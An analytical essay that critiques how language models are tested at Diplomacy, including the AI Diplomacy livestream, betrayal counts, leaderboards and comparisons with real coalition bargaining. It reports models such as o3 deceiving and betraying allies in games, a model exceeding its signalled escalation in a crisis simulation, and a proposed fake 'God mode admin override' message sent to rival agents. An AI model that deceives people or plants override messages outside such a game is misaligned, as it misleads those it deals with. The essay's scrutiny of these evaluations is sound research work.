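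A new starting position, drawn at random for each game, is safer for this check than a published variant, which the model may also have seen in training. The DipNet archive includes 16,633 games on non-standard maps, and the rules of Welfare Diplomacy have been in print since 2023.

The event-worlds paper reports a similar test of models that predict boards. Two copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, were trained on seven-player games and then tested on two-player games on the same map. The copy that had already learned from general text predicted 61.1% of the two-player boards correctly when given every player's orders, about the same share as in seven-player games. The copy with no earlier training failed because it kept writing boards with seven players. Training on one kind of game can therefore leave a model unable to handle another format, though neither copy had to choose a move.

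**Archived games.** The model gets a position from a real game and has to supply the orders that came next. DipNet predicted a power's full set of orders correctly 23.5% of the time. If turns were independent, a player that good would get five in a row right with a probability of

0.235⁵ ≈ 0.07%

or about once in 1,400 attempts. A language model that did this often would almost certainly be remembering the game. The researcher should pick busy turns, since players in a stalemate repeat the same orders for years. Messages are even better evidence, because nobody reproduces a stranger's joke and spelling mistakes by skill.

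There is already some evidence against this kind of recall. In the event-worlds study, GPT-6 Sol was also given only one player's orders from games in the DipNet archive, which dates from 2019. It correctly predicted 7.5% of the next boards, compared with 7.7% for a program that carried out those orders and left everyone else in place. On movement turns it stayed below 2%, even when it was given the ten preceding phases to help it recall the game. Skill hardly helps on those turns, so a model that remembered the games would have scored noticeably higher. However, the unusual notation may have prevented recall that a copy of the original web page would have triggered.

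These games all predate the model, so the experiment could not compare them with newer ones. The same researchers made that comparison for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. GPT-6 Sol said it knew the outcome of 68.1% of the older questions, and it gave the correct outcome for 98.8% of those. It said it knew none of the outcomes for questions from 2026. But a model can know how something ended without doing any better on the task. GPT-6 Sol's forecasts of price changes over the next hour were no worse on the newer questions. When it was given all the orders, 57.5% of its forecasts were correct on the newer questions and 54.6% on the older ones.

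For Diplomacy, the older and newer games would have to come from similar players. The administrator who chose the 4,000 webDiplomacy games looked for experienced, reliable players and left out games with missed turns. If the newer games were taken from the site without the same filtering, they would be messier and harder to predict, and the difference would look like contamination.

An unfamiliar board may simply be harder, and testing a specialist program on it can show how much harder. Pleiss and colleagues used Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that learned by playing itself, for this comparison. It made only legal moves on the random boards, but played worse than on familiar ones.

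How much worse the play gets depends on whether the losses are compared as a ratio or as a difference. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's average loss per move was about 16 times as large on the random boards as on the familiar ones. The engine's loss was about 14 times as large on its worst set as on its best, so the ratios make the two look equally dependent on familiar positions. The difference was about eight pawns' worth of advantage per move for GPT-5 and half a pawn for the engine. GPT-5's figure includes a ten-pawn penalty for each illegal move. A Diplomacy study should report both the ratio and the difference, and count illegal orders separately.

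Programs trained for a game can also depend on its usual starting position. A small chess network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) fell from a rating of 2054 to 1539 when the starting positions of the pieces were shuffled. The network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) followed the rules on unfamiliar boards but only partly adapted its strategy. Against people, though, it played shuffled chess nearly as well as ordinary chess, perhaps because the people couldn't use their usual openings either. In a Diplomacy game among seven language models, a new map may likewise weaken every player and leave the ranking unchanged.

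The choice of program depends on how the game is changed. DipNet receives the map as a grid of connections without province names, so renaming provinces can't affect it, but it could show how much harder a new starting position is. DipLLM, from Xu and colleagues, has real place names in its prompt and would suit the renaming test. Neither program negotiates, so neither can show whether a model's way of negotiating comes from its training data.

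## Judging the public Diplomacy contests between models

Most people who know that language models play Diplomacy heard about it from AI Diplomacy, a livestream that Every launched on Twitch on June 5, 2025. Alex Duffy, then the company's head of AI training, built it with his friend Tyler Marques, a developer. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said publicly that he liked the idea of testing models by having them play each other, and Noam Brown, who helped build CICERO, had said publicly that he wanted to see the leading models play Diplomacy. Eighteen models took part, seven to a game. Under Every's rules, each model could send up to five messages before every set of orders, and some games lasted 36 hours.

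The headline result was that OpenAI's o3 won most of the games by deceiving the other players. *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), an article published the following week by the Indian news site Firstpost, reports 15 games, one win for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several near misses for DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic's Claude models tended to play peacefully, and Duffy said in an October 2025 interview, Every's *We Taught AI to Play Games*, that they never won.

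The number of games is uncertain. Every's newsletter mentioned "dozens", but perhaps only 15 were finished. If so, 18 models shared 105 seats, an average of fewer than six each. A model as good as its opponents would win none of six games about 40% of the time. The three Claude models had about 17 seats between them, so if they were average players, the chance that none would win was about 7%. Their lack of a win is some evidence that they played worse than average, but it doesn't show why.

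### The stories that spread

Two stories about o3 spread most widely. In one, it wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was ready to "exploit German collapse". In the other, it lured Claude out of an alliance with Gemini with the prospect of a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude and won. Only paying subscribers can read the account of how each model played in Every's launch article, so many people learned these stories from retellings like Firstpost's. Firstpost calls the winner "ChatGPT 3.0", which suggests that it didn't check the details very closely.

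The newsletter from Every broadly supports the first story but does not quote the diary. In the game it describes, o3, playing Italy, assured Gemini's Germany of its friendship while arranging its downfall, and kept different players believing different things for more than 40 game years. It also describes o3 leading a "stop Germany coalition" while secretly keeping Germany alive, then taking the victory itself. This could be the game with the four-way draw, but its account includes neither Claude nor a draw.

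Duffy says in the interview that Claude kept pushing for a draw, although the instructions explicitly ruled one out. If o3 offered Claude a four-way draw, the rules didn't allow it, and Claude's first mistake was about the game rather than about o3. Duffy credits Claude's behaviour to its morals, and Dan Shipper, Every's chief executive, says that it lost because it was too honest. But a player that aims for a result the rules exclude will lose whether it is honest or not. Running the same games with draws allowed would help show whether Claude was acting on principle or had misread the rules.

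The most quoted line came from R1: "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Duffy wrote that the model had chosen aggression "unprompted". Nobody had asked for that sentence, but R1 was playing a war game, and the prompts in the later benchmark by Duffy and colleagues set the goal of "world domination". If the livestream prompts were similar, they strongly encouraged aggression.

Every's team also had many messages to choose from. With five messages per power per turn, a 15-year game allows up to 1,050 messages, so 15 such games could produce more than 15,000. If one message in a thousand was memorably sinister, for whatever reason, the team would have had about 15 to quote. It also had good reason to look for them, because it wanted an audience. Duffy explains that this is why the team gave the games a 3D display, music and synthetic narration, and almost 50,000 people watched.

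### A game that readers can check

The project's *Diplomacy Game Analysis* (2025) covers one game from May 2025, which o3 won as Germany. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Italy, Grok 3 Russia, and Gemini 2.5 Pro England. The analysis counts 228 notable moments and ranks the ten "most interesting".

| Type of moment | Whole game | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 101 (44%) | 1 |
| Betrayal | 84 (37%) | 7 |
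| Playing both sides | 43 (19%) | 2 |

Cooperation was the most common type of moment, but the highlights included almost none of it. Journalists had to rely on a selection from many games, presumably chosen in a similar way.

The analysis does show o3 deceiving other models, and one game is enough to establish that a model can do this. In spring 1912, o3 told both Italy and Russia that its army in Galicia would withdraw to Silesia, then sent it into Budapest. In autumn 1914, it assured Russia that the army in Silesia would stay where it was, then used that army to take Warsaw. It could easily have kept both promises, and it gained a supply centre each time by breaking them.

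Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears as the offender in five of the nine hostile moments in the top ten, though most of those five are unconvincing on a closer look. o3 is the offender in two. Claude's count is surprising because Every soon described the Claudes as too cooperative to deceive anyone, even to survive.

Two of them concern a promise to help Germany attack Warsaw from Galicia. Claude repeatedly said that its army in Rumania would support the attack, in 1908 and again in 1909, but the army held both times. The analysis gives each of these moments ten out of ten. But Rumania doesn't border Warsaw, and a unit can support an attack only on a province that it could enter itself. The promised order was therefore illegal, and even a loyal player couldn't have carried it out. Apparently Claude, o3 and whoever scored the moments all missed this.

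According to a third entry, Italy broke an alliance with Austria in 1907. The entry describes the promise as "not explicitly stated in the provided text snippet", and the scorer inferred one from a reference to an old ally. The quoted wording suggests that the scorer was a language model. The entry also places the attack in the winter phase, when players can only add and remove units.

The remaining two entries describe the same event. In spring 1902, after repeatedly assuring Austria of peace, Claude moved its army from Venice into Trieste. This one looks like a real stab, and it is enough to show that some Claude model of the time would betray an ally. It doesn't refute Every's narrower claim, made on the product-launch site Product Hunt, that Claude Opus 4 refused to do so, because Opus 4 wasn't in this game.

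So we can't calculate a betrayal rate from the 84 reported betrayals, because some of them aren't betrayals and the analysis doesn't count the promises that players kept.

### Do the models have personalities?

Lacort and Alfaro write in *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, and Other AI Models Play* that the contest revealed the models' "algorithmic personalities". Duffy also describes very distinct personalities, with o3 building coalitions and weakening whoever grew too strong, while Gemini 2.5 Pro simply executed its moves well. Anyone who watched several games probably noticed such differences.

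The models' apparent personalities may not last from game to game. Every itself reported that R1 tended to change its personality with the country it played, which fits better with a model acting out whatever role the map suggests than with a fixed character. The line-up also changed between games. Scheming works better against trusting partners, so some of o3's success may have depended on how often it played with models like Claude. In their small games, Shi and colleagues found that how often a model broke its word changed with both the game and the other players.

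The best evidence that Claude plays gently is a measurement that Every published in August 2025. As most models gained supply centres, they labelled more of the other powers as enemies. According to Every, Claude Opus 4 was the only exception and became friendlier as it grew stronger. This is better evidence than an anecdote because it doesn't depend on one striking message, but it measures how the models labelled other powers, not the orders they submitted.

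Claude has also behaved less gently in a simulated nuclear crisis. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* describes how Claude did almost exactly what it signalled while the stakes were low, which built trust, and then repeatedly went further than it had said it would once the conflict escalated. It did this only in scenarios without a deadline. Whether an observer thought the model honest would have depended on whether they saw the opening moves or the later ones.

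### From a livestream to a company

In August 2025, Every announced a contest called Battle of the Bots, with a $1,000 prize. Entrants would write a prompt, lock it in and let their agent play Diplomacy for them. Every planned the contest for September but had not yet held it when Duffy recorded the October interview. The invited players included Diplomacy champions and winners from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Duffy wondered whether the winner would be an expert on the game, a skilled prompt writer, or somebody whose agent sent every enemy a fake "God mode admin override" telling it to be an ally. Because a contest like this compares the people who write the prompts, its result would be little evidence of which model plays best, and a win using the fake override would be little evidence of skill at Diplomacy.

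That October the project became a company, Good Start Labs, led by Duffy. In Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games*, Shipper lists the investors as General Catalyst, Inovia, Every and individuals from leading AI laboratories, including DeepMind. The company produces training data for those laboratories by having models play games. Duffy says it also evaluated models for OpenAI and Cohere and tested GPT-5 before its release. According to Inovia's *About Good Start Labs*, the company had begun working with major laboratories by August 2025.

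Good Start Labs therefore ranks models made by its own customers. There is no sign that it favours them, and Cohere's Command A came eighth of twelve in the 2025 benchmark. A critic might worry more about the incentive to tell a good story than the incentive to flatter a client. The announcement gives some support to that worry, because in it Shipper presents lying, cheating and betrayal as what makes the data valuable for research on deception. Every, which owns part of the company, published the launch article, the newsletter and the interview, which Shipper conducted. None of this makes the results false, but fewer people would have had a reason to promote a dull finding, such as that most broken promises were bad orders.

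The company's leaderboard is called Diplomacy Arena. In the announcement, Shipper promises three rankings, for winning, for betraying allies and for how much a prompt changes a model's behaviour, but doesn't explain how the company calculates them. CodeSOTA, a site that compares tests for AI models and sells private ones, has a page titled *Diplomacy Arena* that reproduces a performance score for 15 models. Gemini 3 Pro leads with 60%, and AFM-4.5B is last with 31%. CodeSOTA doesn't give the number of games, the opponents or the margins of error, or explain what a score of 100% would mean.

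Five of the 15 also appear in the benchmark by Duffy and colleagues.

| Model | Game Score, 2025 benchmark | Diplomacy Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | 58% |
| Kimi K2 | 40.6 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | 57% |
| o4-mini | 39.1 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 | 38% |

The benchmark and the Arena rank the models in nearly the same order, which is mildly reassuring, though both lists come from one project and may share games. The gaps between models are very different. o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick are level in the benchmark but seven points apart in the Arena, and we can't tell whether that difference is meaningful without knowing the number of games. Llama also came third from last in the Arena, although Duffy had named it alongside o3 as one of the biggest schemers. Either scheming alone doesn't win many games, or the impression from the livestream was wrong.

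CodeSOTA lists the best public result for each model, which favors models tested with several prompts. GPT-5, for example, needed an aggressive prompt to play well and scores 54% with minimal reasoning. The site also treats the spread between the top and bottom scores as a sign that the test distinguishes models well, but random noise also widens that spread.

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks fourth on this list with 57%, months after Claude models were said to be too honest to win. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the list doesn't show how well the leading models of December 2026 play.

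### Has Claude become the liar?

In September 2026, an X user called sensho posted a chart in which Claude models lie and betray more than any other family, while GPT-6 Astra does neither and is the strongest player. No data or description of the games has surfaced to support the chart.

If the chart is right, it reverses the picture from 2025, but that need not mean Claude's character changed dramatically. For one thing, these would be different models. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two of the three Claudes on the livestream, had already retired by then, and their successors were trained differently.

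The prompts may also have differed. Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, another public Diplomacy league, shows how much they can matter. People compete there by submitting prompts for Claude, which plays all seven powers except where an entrant uses one of two scripted programs. After 475 rounds, the seven entrants' ratings ranged from 850 to 1158. If the scale works like the one in chess, the top entrant would beat the bottom one about 85% of the time. Ratings measure success, not honesty, but if a prompt can make this much difference to how well Claude plays, it can presumably also change how Claude treats its allies.

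Results also depend on the opponents, as they did in the small games, so a chart based on games between different models could look very different from one based on self-play.

Judges can also disagree about what counts as a lie. One would call the promise about Rumania and Warsaw a betrayal, and another would call it a blunder. A model that makes many detailed promises also gives the judge more chances to find a broken one. Softmax partly avoids this problem by letting players attach formal pledges to their messages, such as to keep the peace, stay out of a province or support another player. Its software checks the orders and records each breach as a stab. The judge therefore doesn't have to guess whether a pledge was broken, but a model can still lie in the free text.

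The contrast may also be smaller than it looks, since the peaceful Claude of 2025 had already taken Trieste. GPT-6 Astra bluffed superbly as the Demon in Patel's Clocktower games, so if it really does win at Diplomacy without lying, that is most likely because it doesn't need to lie.

### What the organisers got right

The project is easiest to defend for its openness. Duffy's team published the promises, the orders and the code, although a trailer and a ranking would have been enough for publicity. Readers can therefore criticise the play in detail, for example by checking a map and seeing that Rumania doesn't touch Warsaw.

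The attention also helped the research. Duffy says researchers got in touch after seeing the early work online, and two of those he thanks, Sam Paech and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, became co-authors of *Democratizing Diplomacy*. Five of the paper's seven authors work outside Good Start Labs. The study replaced the changing line-ups with a fixed seat and fixed opponents, and o3 came first again, though not by a clear margin.

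The study didn't settle the two claims that made the project famous. Its promise tracker covered neither o3 nor any Claude model, so it couldn't show how often o3 broke its promises or how often Claude kept them. Little time remains to run games with these models, because Claude Opus 4 is no longer available and o3 soon won't be. A new judge could still review the saved messages and orders, after checking which promises described legal moves.

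## Comparing the game with real coalition politics

Diplomacy players and politicians both build coalitions, so a model that wins at the game might also be good at helping a party form a government or a foreign ministry prepare for a summit. Two real negotiations show how far the comparison holds. In 2019, three parties formed a coalition government in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. In 1978, the leaders of seven large economies met in Bonn and agreed on a package of economic policies. They made political pledges rather than a formal treaty, but the bargaining was similar.

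| | Diplomacy | Coalition government | Agreement among states |
|---|---|---|---|
| What players can gain | Shares of a fixed 34 centres | A limited number of ministries, plus policies that several parties want | Often something for everybody |
| Who enforces a deal | Nobody | Parliament, once it passes a law | Sometimes a court or treaty body, often only reputation |
| Weight of each player | Nearly equal at the start | Unequal numbers of seats | Very unequal economies and armies |
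| Who has to agree | One player per power | Leaders, then party members and legislators | Leaders, then ministries, legislatures and voters |
| Facts | Everyone sees the same board | Parties dispute costs and effects | Governments dispute them too, and keep secrets |
| When it ends | Often in a known final year | At an election, after which the parties may need each other again | No fixed end |
| What losing means | Elimination | Opposition, with a chance to return | A worse deal, and almost always survival |

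### Three parties and 63 votes

The Flemish parliament has 124 seats, so a majority takes 63. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulate the 2019 coalition talks, with 35 seats for the nationalist N-VA, 19 for the Christian democratic CD&V and 16 for the liberal Open Vld.

| Parties | Seats | Majority? |
|---|---|---|
| N-VA and CD&V | 54 | No, 9 short |
| N-VA and Open Vld | 51 | No, 12 short |
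| CD&V and Open Vld | 35 | No, 28 short |
| All three | 70 | Yes, with 7 to spare |

Open Vld has fewer than half as many seats as N-VA, but this coalition needs both parties for its majority. Open Vld's bargaining strength depends on parties outside the coalition. If N-VA and CD&V can find another partner with at least nine seats, they can threaten to replace Open Vld. If they can't, Open Vld can demand a lot. The leaders also need their own members' votes, because the coalition loses its majority if eight of its 70 members rebel.

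In Diplomacy, allies can't win by pooling their supply centres, because one power has to hold 18. If France, Italy and Austria hold nine, six and four, they have 19 between them but haven't won. Allies can't simply add up their armies either. A one-centre power can be indispensable, but only because of where its unit stands, whereas a seat in parliament counts the same wherever its holder comes from.

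The parties in this example must also divide the ministries. The sociologist William Gamson proposed in *A Theory of Coalition Formation* (1961) that partners expect shares in proportion to what they contribute. N-VA brings half of the coalition's seats, so it would get half of the ministries. But if all three parties are equally able to prevent a government, each could argue for a third.

Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) give a reason to expect proportional shares even from selfish bargainers. In their model of weighted voting, small parties can usually substitute for large ones. Nobody will give a party with 20 seats more than two parties with ten seats each would together accept, so the share per seat evens out. The argument does not apply to these three parties because there are no such substitutes among them.

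### Fixed prizes and shared gains

The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that a coalition competing for a fixed prize should be no larger than necessary to win, because every extra partner takes a share. Diplomacy players follow the same logic when they eliminate a weak power to make a draw more valuable to the rest.

In a legislature, a lot also depends on who makes the offer, as Baron and Ferejohn (1989) show in *Bargaining in Legislatures*. In a simple case, seven legislators divide a dollar by majority vote. A random draw picks one of them to propose a division, which the others can't amend. If they reject it, a second draw picks the next proposer, and if that proposal fails too, nobody gets anything. The second proposer can therefore keep the whole dollar. Before the second draw, each legislator has a one-in-seven chance of being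 chosen, which is worth about 14 cents. The first proposer needs only three more votes, so she does best by offering three colleagues about 14 cents each, giving the other three nothing and keeping about 57 cents.

In general, with *n* legislators, the proposer keeps

1 − δ(n − 1) ÷ 2n

where δ is at most 1 and measures how little people mind waiting. If they hate waiting, δ is small and they accept less. When Baron and Ferejohn allow amendments, the proposer has to spread the money more widely and agreement can take longer. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) found both of these effects in experiments with people. Proposers got more than their partners with or without amendments, and without them the groups moved towards the smallest majority that could win.

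A proposer who tries to keep everything has to be very sure of how the others reason. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) gives an example in which Alice, Bob and Carol take turns, in that order, proposing how to split a dollar. If all three proposals fail, each gets a default payment. Suppose Alice's is ten cents and Bob's is higher. Carol, proposing last, would buy Alice's vote for ten cents and keep 90. Bob knows this, so on the second turn he would offer Alice the same ten cents, and Carol would get nothing. Alice can therefore propose to keep the whole dollar, because Carol has nothing to gain by refusing. But if Alice suspects that Carol hasn't worked this out, it is safer to offer something to Carol or to both of the others.

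Diplomacy has no such proposer. Any player can suggest anything to any other, and France can attack Munich without putting the plan to a vote. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model can draft a proposal that will pass.

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes the Bonn summit as the clearest case of a summit that left every participant happier. West Germany agreed to extra government stimulus worth 1% of its national product, the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan pledged to aim for 7% growth. Each government cared about something different, so they could trade concessions in a package. In ordinary Diplomacy, the players cannot all gain at once. In Welfare Diplomacy they can, but they don't have to work out which policies would produce those gains.

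Parties may still bargain hard when they share gains. *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods* (Volden and Wiseman, 2007) models legislators who divide a budget between projects for their own districts and goods that benefit everyone. If a proposer's partners badly want the common good, they will accept a deal that contains only a little of it, so their enthusiasm can lead the proposer to provide less of it and spend more on the home district.

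### The people behind the negotiator

Putnam describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. A leader bargains with other governments and also with ministries, parties, legislators and interest groups at home, and a deal has to be acceptable to both groups. Robert Strauss, who led the American side in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, recalled spending as much time negotiating with American industry, labor and Congress as with foreign governments.

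Putnam argues that agreement at Bonn was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what other governments were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favored the stimulus but posed as reluctant and "let himself be pushed". American officials who wanted a tougher energy policy sometimes invited foreign negotiators to put more pressure on the United States.

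A Diplomacy player only has to persuade the other players, while a real negotiator may also need approval at home. If Italy tells France that its generals would never accept a withdrawal from Tyrolia, the claim is made up, because the game has no generals. In real talks a claim like this may be true, and the opposition at home may be the main obstacle to a deal. Before the Falklands War of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements that then failed at home.

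A researcher could extend the harness by giving each power a council of five other models with different private aims. An alliance would take effect only if three of them approved it. This would test whether a negotiator can get its own side to approve an alliance, which no version of Diplomacy now tests, but it would require many more model calls.

### Promises, facts and time

Diplomacy and real coalition politics differ less in enforcement than they seem to. No court could have made the leaders keep their word after Bonn, yet they carried out nearly all of their pledges. The legislators in Baron and Ferejohn's model can't make binding promises about future votes either. But a legislature, unlike Diplomacy, can settle a matter by vote, and officials then carry out the result even if the losers object.

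Real promises are also harder to score. President Carter pledged to raise American oil prices to world levels by the end of 1980. His political advisers had the most painful part postponed until after that year's election, and the plan brought prices to world levels by October 1981. Putnam still counts the pledge as fulfilled. A tracker like the one Duffy and colleagues built, which checks promises only against the next turn, would have recorded the delay as a betrayal.

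Diplomacy players can all see where every army is, whereas governments can disagree about the situation they are negotiating over. At the 1978 Bonn summit, governments agreed that the world economy was in trouble but not on whether cautious German and Japanese budgets or American energy policy was more to blame. Economists later disagreed about whether the deal had been wise, so a researcher who wanted to score the negotiators would first have to take a side.

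Some tactics stop working when the same people deal with each other repeatedly. Zijlstra, the expert player quoted by Dharna and colleagues, gives a strategic reason for CICERO's honest messages: each lie makes the other player less likely to believe the next one. CICERO went silent before betraying an ally, and also when an ally rejected its plan and proposed one that suited it less. Its usual excuse, that it had missed the message, became less convincing with repetition. Coalition partners meet every week for years, so a minister who kept using that excuse would soon lose their goodwill.

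Zijlstra's account of Diplodocus, Meta's no-press program, suggests that a program can take more risk than a human player. As Germany, it built fleets and sent all its forces towards Scandinavia, leaving its western border open. This worked because most French players saw no threat and didn't attack. As England, it once gave up its entire homeland and later won it back. Zijlstra suspects that people would score better on average if they copied the German opening, but doesn't play it in full because it could lose a game that was going well.

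The average result matters most for a program that plays thousands of games. A government has one country to lose and can't start again, so an adviser that habitually took gambles because they succeed on average would have a serious fault. This account comes from one player, Zijlstra, who worked on these programs, but the examples are specific and the reasoning doesn't depend on Zijlstra's authority.

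### What might carry over

Despite these differences, governments and Diplomacy players face some of the same problems. Both have to judge whom to trust before they know whether the other side will keep its promises. Germany had to commit to spending money without knowing whether Congress would let Carter keep the American side of the bargain, much as France in the game has to order the attack on Munich before seeing Italy's orders.

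Timing matters too, because a player who breaks an alliance too early has enemies for the rest of the game, and a party that walks out of coalition talks too early may end up in opposition. The order in which a negotiator approaches people also matters. Once N-VA has CD&V's agreement, it can tell Open Vld that only nine seats are missing. Similarly, France might get Austria's promise to stay out of Tyrolia before asking Italy for support, because Italy's help is worth little without that promise. In both settings, negotiators have to persuade people who know the negotiators want something.

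Some evidence also suggests that ordinary social skill helps in these games. In Cooperate to Compete, students and staff with no tactical coaching did about as well as the best model. But that is evidence of skill carrying over from life to the game. Choosing a negotiating assistant by its Diplomacy score relies on skill carrying over from the game to life, and a model may have learned ways of winning that people don't use.

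### General ability or coalition skill?

The only published figure relating the 2025 Diplomacy benchmark to anything outside it is its correlation of 0.65 with Chatbot Arena ratings. With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.89, so the true relationship could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

Duffy and colleagues take the correlation to mean that general reasoning ability carries over to strategic play. That is probably right, but it doesn't help anyone measure coalition skill. A general ability to follow long instructions and avoid mistakes would raise a model's score on nearly any test. If Diplomacy scores predicted success in coalition talks only for that reason, Chatbot Arena scores could be used instead, and there would be no need to run the games.

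Most of the correlation comes from a gap between two groups of models. Five of the 12 had Arena ratings between 1396 and 1451 and averaged 39.2 points at Diplomacy. The other seven had ratings between 1316 and 1349 and averaged 33.5. Within the lower group, the models with better ratings tended to do worse at Diplomacy (a correlation of −0.53), although seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest rating but scored 38.1, while Gemma 3 12B was rated 24 points higher and came last with 29.4.

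The benchmark therefore measures something besides what Arena voters like. The correlation of 0.65, squared, means that Arena ratings account for about 42% of the variance in the models' average scores. If the published margins are 95% intervals, luck accounts for only about 8%. The remaining half or so could be coalition skill, but it could just as well be skill at writing legal orders, a willingness to attack when the prompt says to, or a style that happens to work on six copies of Devstral-Small.

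### Models and real coalition agreements

A few researchers have tested models on real coalitions. In *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents*, Moghimifar, Li and colleagues (2024) used two-party governments formed in six European countries between 2011 and 2013. Two models played the parties and discussed their manifestos sentence by sentence, supporting, opposing or rewording each one for up to three rounds. The researchers then checked whether the models had correctly predicted which sentences the real agreement included fully, partly or not at all.

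Their measure, macro F1, is 100 for perfect predictions and about 30 for random guesses. GPT-3.5, the best of the three models, averaged 46.5 over the 12 parties. When the researchers showed it each sentence and asked whether it would be in the agreement, without any negotiation, it averaged 45.7. Moghimifar and colleagues conclude that the simulated negotiation does better, but a gap of 0.8 points is little reason to run one. The models are also very old. GPT-4 supplied the correct answers, and no person checked them.

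Van Mulders and colleagues' simulation of the Flemish talks is more ambitious. To keep the models from being too agreeable, they trained three versions of Gemma 3 27B to argue for the three parties. They also gave each version access to its party's 2019 manifesto. A second copy of the N-VA version acted as *formateur*, the politician who leads the talks, and drafted an agreement over four rounds. The researchers repeated this three times for 22 policy areas. Another model then compared each of the 2,629 resulting provisions with the agreement the real parties had signed.

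Of the simulation's provisions, 9.9% were in the real agreement, 35.9% were partly in it, and 54.2% were absent. The simulation did best on education, where a quarter were absent, and worst on finance, where nearly three quarters were. Many of the absent provisions contained invented details, such as a target of spending 1.15% of national product on education. Provisions taken directly from a manifesto were absent 47.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for those that first appeared during the talks.

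Van Mulders and colleagues call a match rate of 45.8% notable, counting full and partial matches together. That rate is hard to judge without knowing how well the manifestos alone would match the real agreement. The older data from six European countries give a rough idea, since about 59% of manifesto sentences there ended up fully or partly in the agreement. The countries and judging models were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that simulated bargaining comes closer to the real agreement than the manifestos do. Gemma 3 also dates from 2025, so its training data could have included the real agreement.

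The simulation does offer a small test of how much each party gets. The researchers gave a party three points for each of its provisions that survived intact, two if it survived in weaker form and one if it was merged with another party's. N-VA got 40.0% of the points, CD&V 31.8% and Open Vld 28.2%. This split is between the equal one that would be expected if each party had a veto and one proportional to their seats (50%, 27% and 23%). However, N-VA's model did the drafting, and the researchers told it how much voting power each party had.

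In both studies, the researchers chose the governing parties in advance, so they tested whether models can predict what a coalition will agree on, not whether models can form one.

### Proposals that couldn't pass

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tests the skill that Baron and Ferejohn's proposer needs. Three copies of one model each represent a different group, and each copy tries to get the most points for its group. One representative publicly asks for a plan, another chooses which plan to propose, and all three vote. If the vote fails, each group gets a fallback payment.

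In one game, the fallback plan was worth 41 points to the proposer and 42 to each of the other players.

| Plan | Proposer | Representative making the request | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| The plan put forward | 77 | 33 | 71 |

All three groups had to agree, and the proposer had that information, but it still chose the plan in which it would score 77 points and another group would lose nine. That group voted no, and the proposer ended up with 41 points, less than either compromise would have given it.

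In 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, only six produced a deal that made everyone better off, although two of the four plans available in each game would have done so. A proposer picking at random would have chosen such a plan in about 30 games. When the software also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of such deals rose to 31. The shortfall came from the proposer's choices, because voters in both versions passed all 37 proposals that helped everyone. Each of the other 83 proposals was rejected by the group that stood to lose from it.

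In an earlier set of games, GPT-4.1 played under both majority and unanimous voting. When the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 proposals passed under majority rule and only two of 24 under unanimity. All 15 came at some group's expense, much as Riker would have predicted.

These experiments are small and use models that are no longer among the strongest, and a better model might not need the hint. Ali also points out that the hint may have worked without any reasoning about votes, since the proposer could have just picked a plan marked with a three. But the experiments test a part of coalition building that Diplomacy leaves out, and they are much easier to interpret than a full game.

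### What tests of foreign policy leave out

There is even less research on negotiation between states. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, July 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 79,954 papers and found 12 that evaluate AI on statecraft. Five deal with real-world questions, such as whether models escalate military crises or favour one side in territorial disputes. The other seven use games, mostly Diplomacy, as a substitute.

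The true number is higher, because the paper cites two benchmarks that are not among the 12, one built on United Nations records and one on foreign-policy decisions. Governments may also have secret tests. But even if the search missed half of the relevant work, the field would be tiny for something that foreign ministries and armed forces are already trying out.

Pozniak and Sania describe four weaknesses in the existing tests.

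- They simplify too much. A typical test scores one or two things, such as price, and ignores whether an agreement lasts or how the parties reached it.
- Hardly any public data come from real diplomacy, because governments don't release them.
- Tests rarely cover the personal side of negotiation, such as building trust, handling anger or respecting another culture.
- Every study defines success differently, so nobody can compare a model that did well in trade talks with one that did well at keeping a ceasefire.

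They also point out that Diplomacy's rules are fixed, while states can negotiate over the rules themselves and even dissolve the institution that enforces them. Changing the board would not remove this difference.

Their answer is to test models on limited tasks with a human in charge, rather than ask whether a model is good at foreign policy. A model might list what each government wants and can't accept, flag ambiguous clauses in a draft or track whether states are complying with an agreement. Experts can check this work against sources. That seems sensible for anyone buying such a system now, but these tests wouldn't show whether a model can persuade a reluctant partner to join a coalition, the question that draws people to Diplomacy.

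### A study that would settle more

Researchers could test whether game scores predict performance in a realistic negotiation by running the same models through both. The games might be full-press Diplomacy, no-press Diplomacy, Cooperate to Compete and Welfare Diplomacy, with rotating seats and the same style of prompt throughout.

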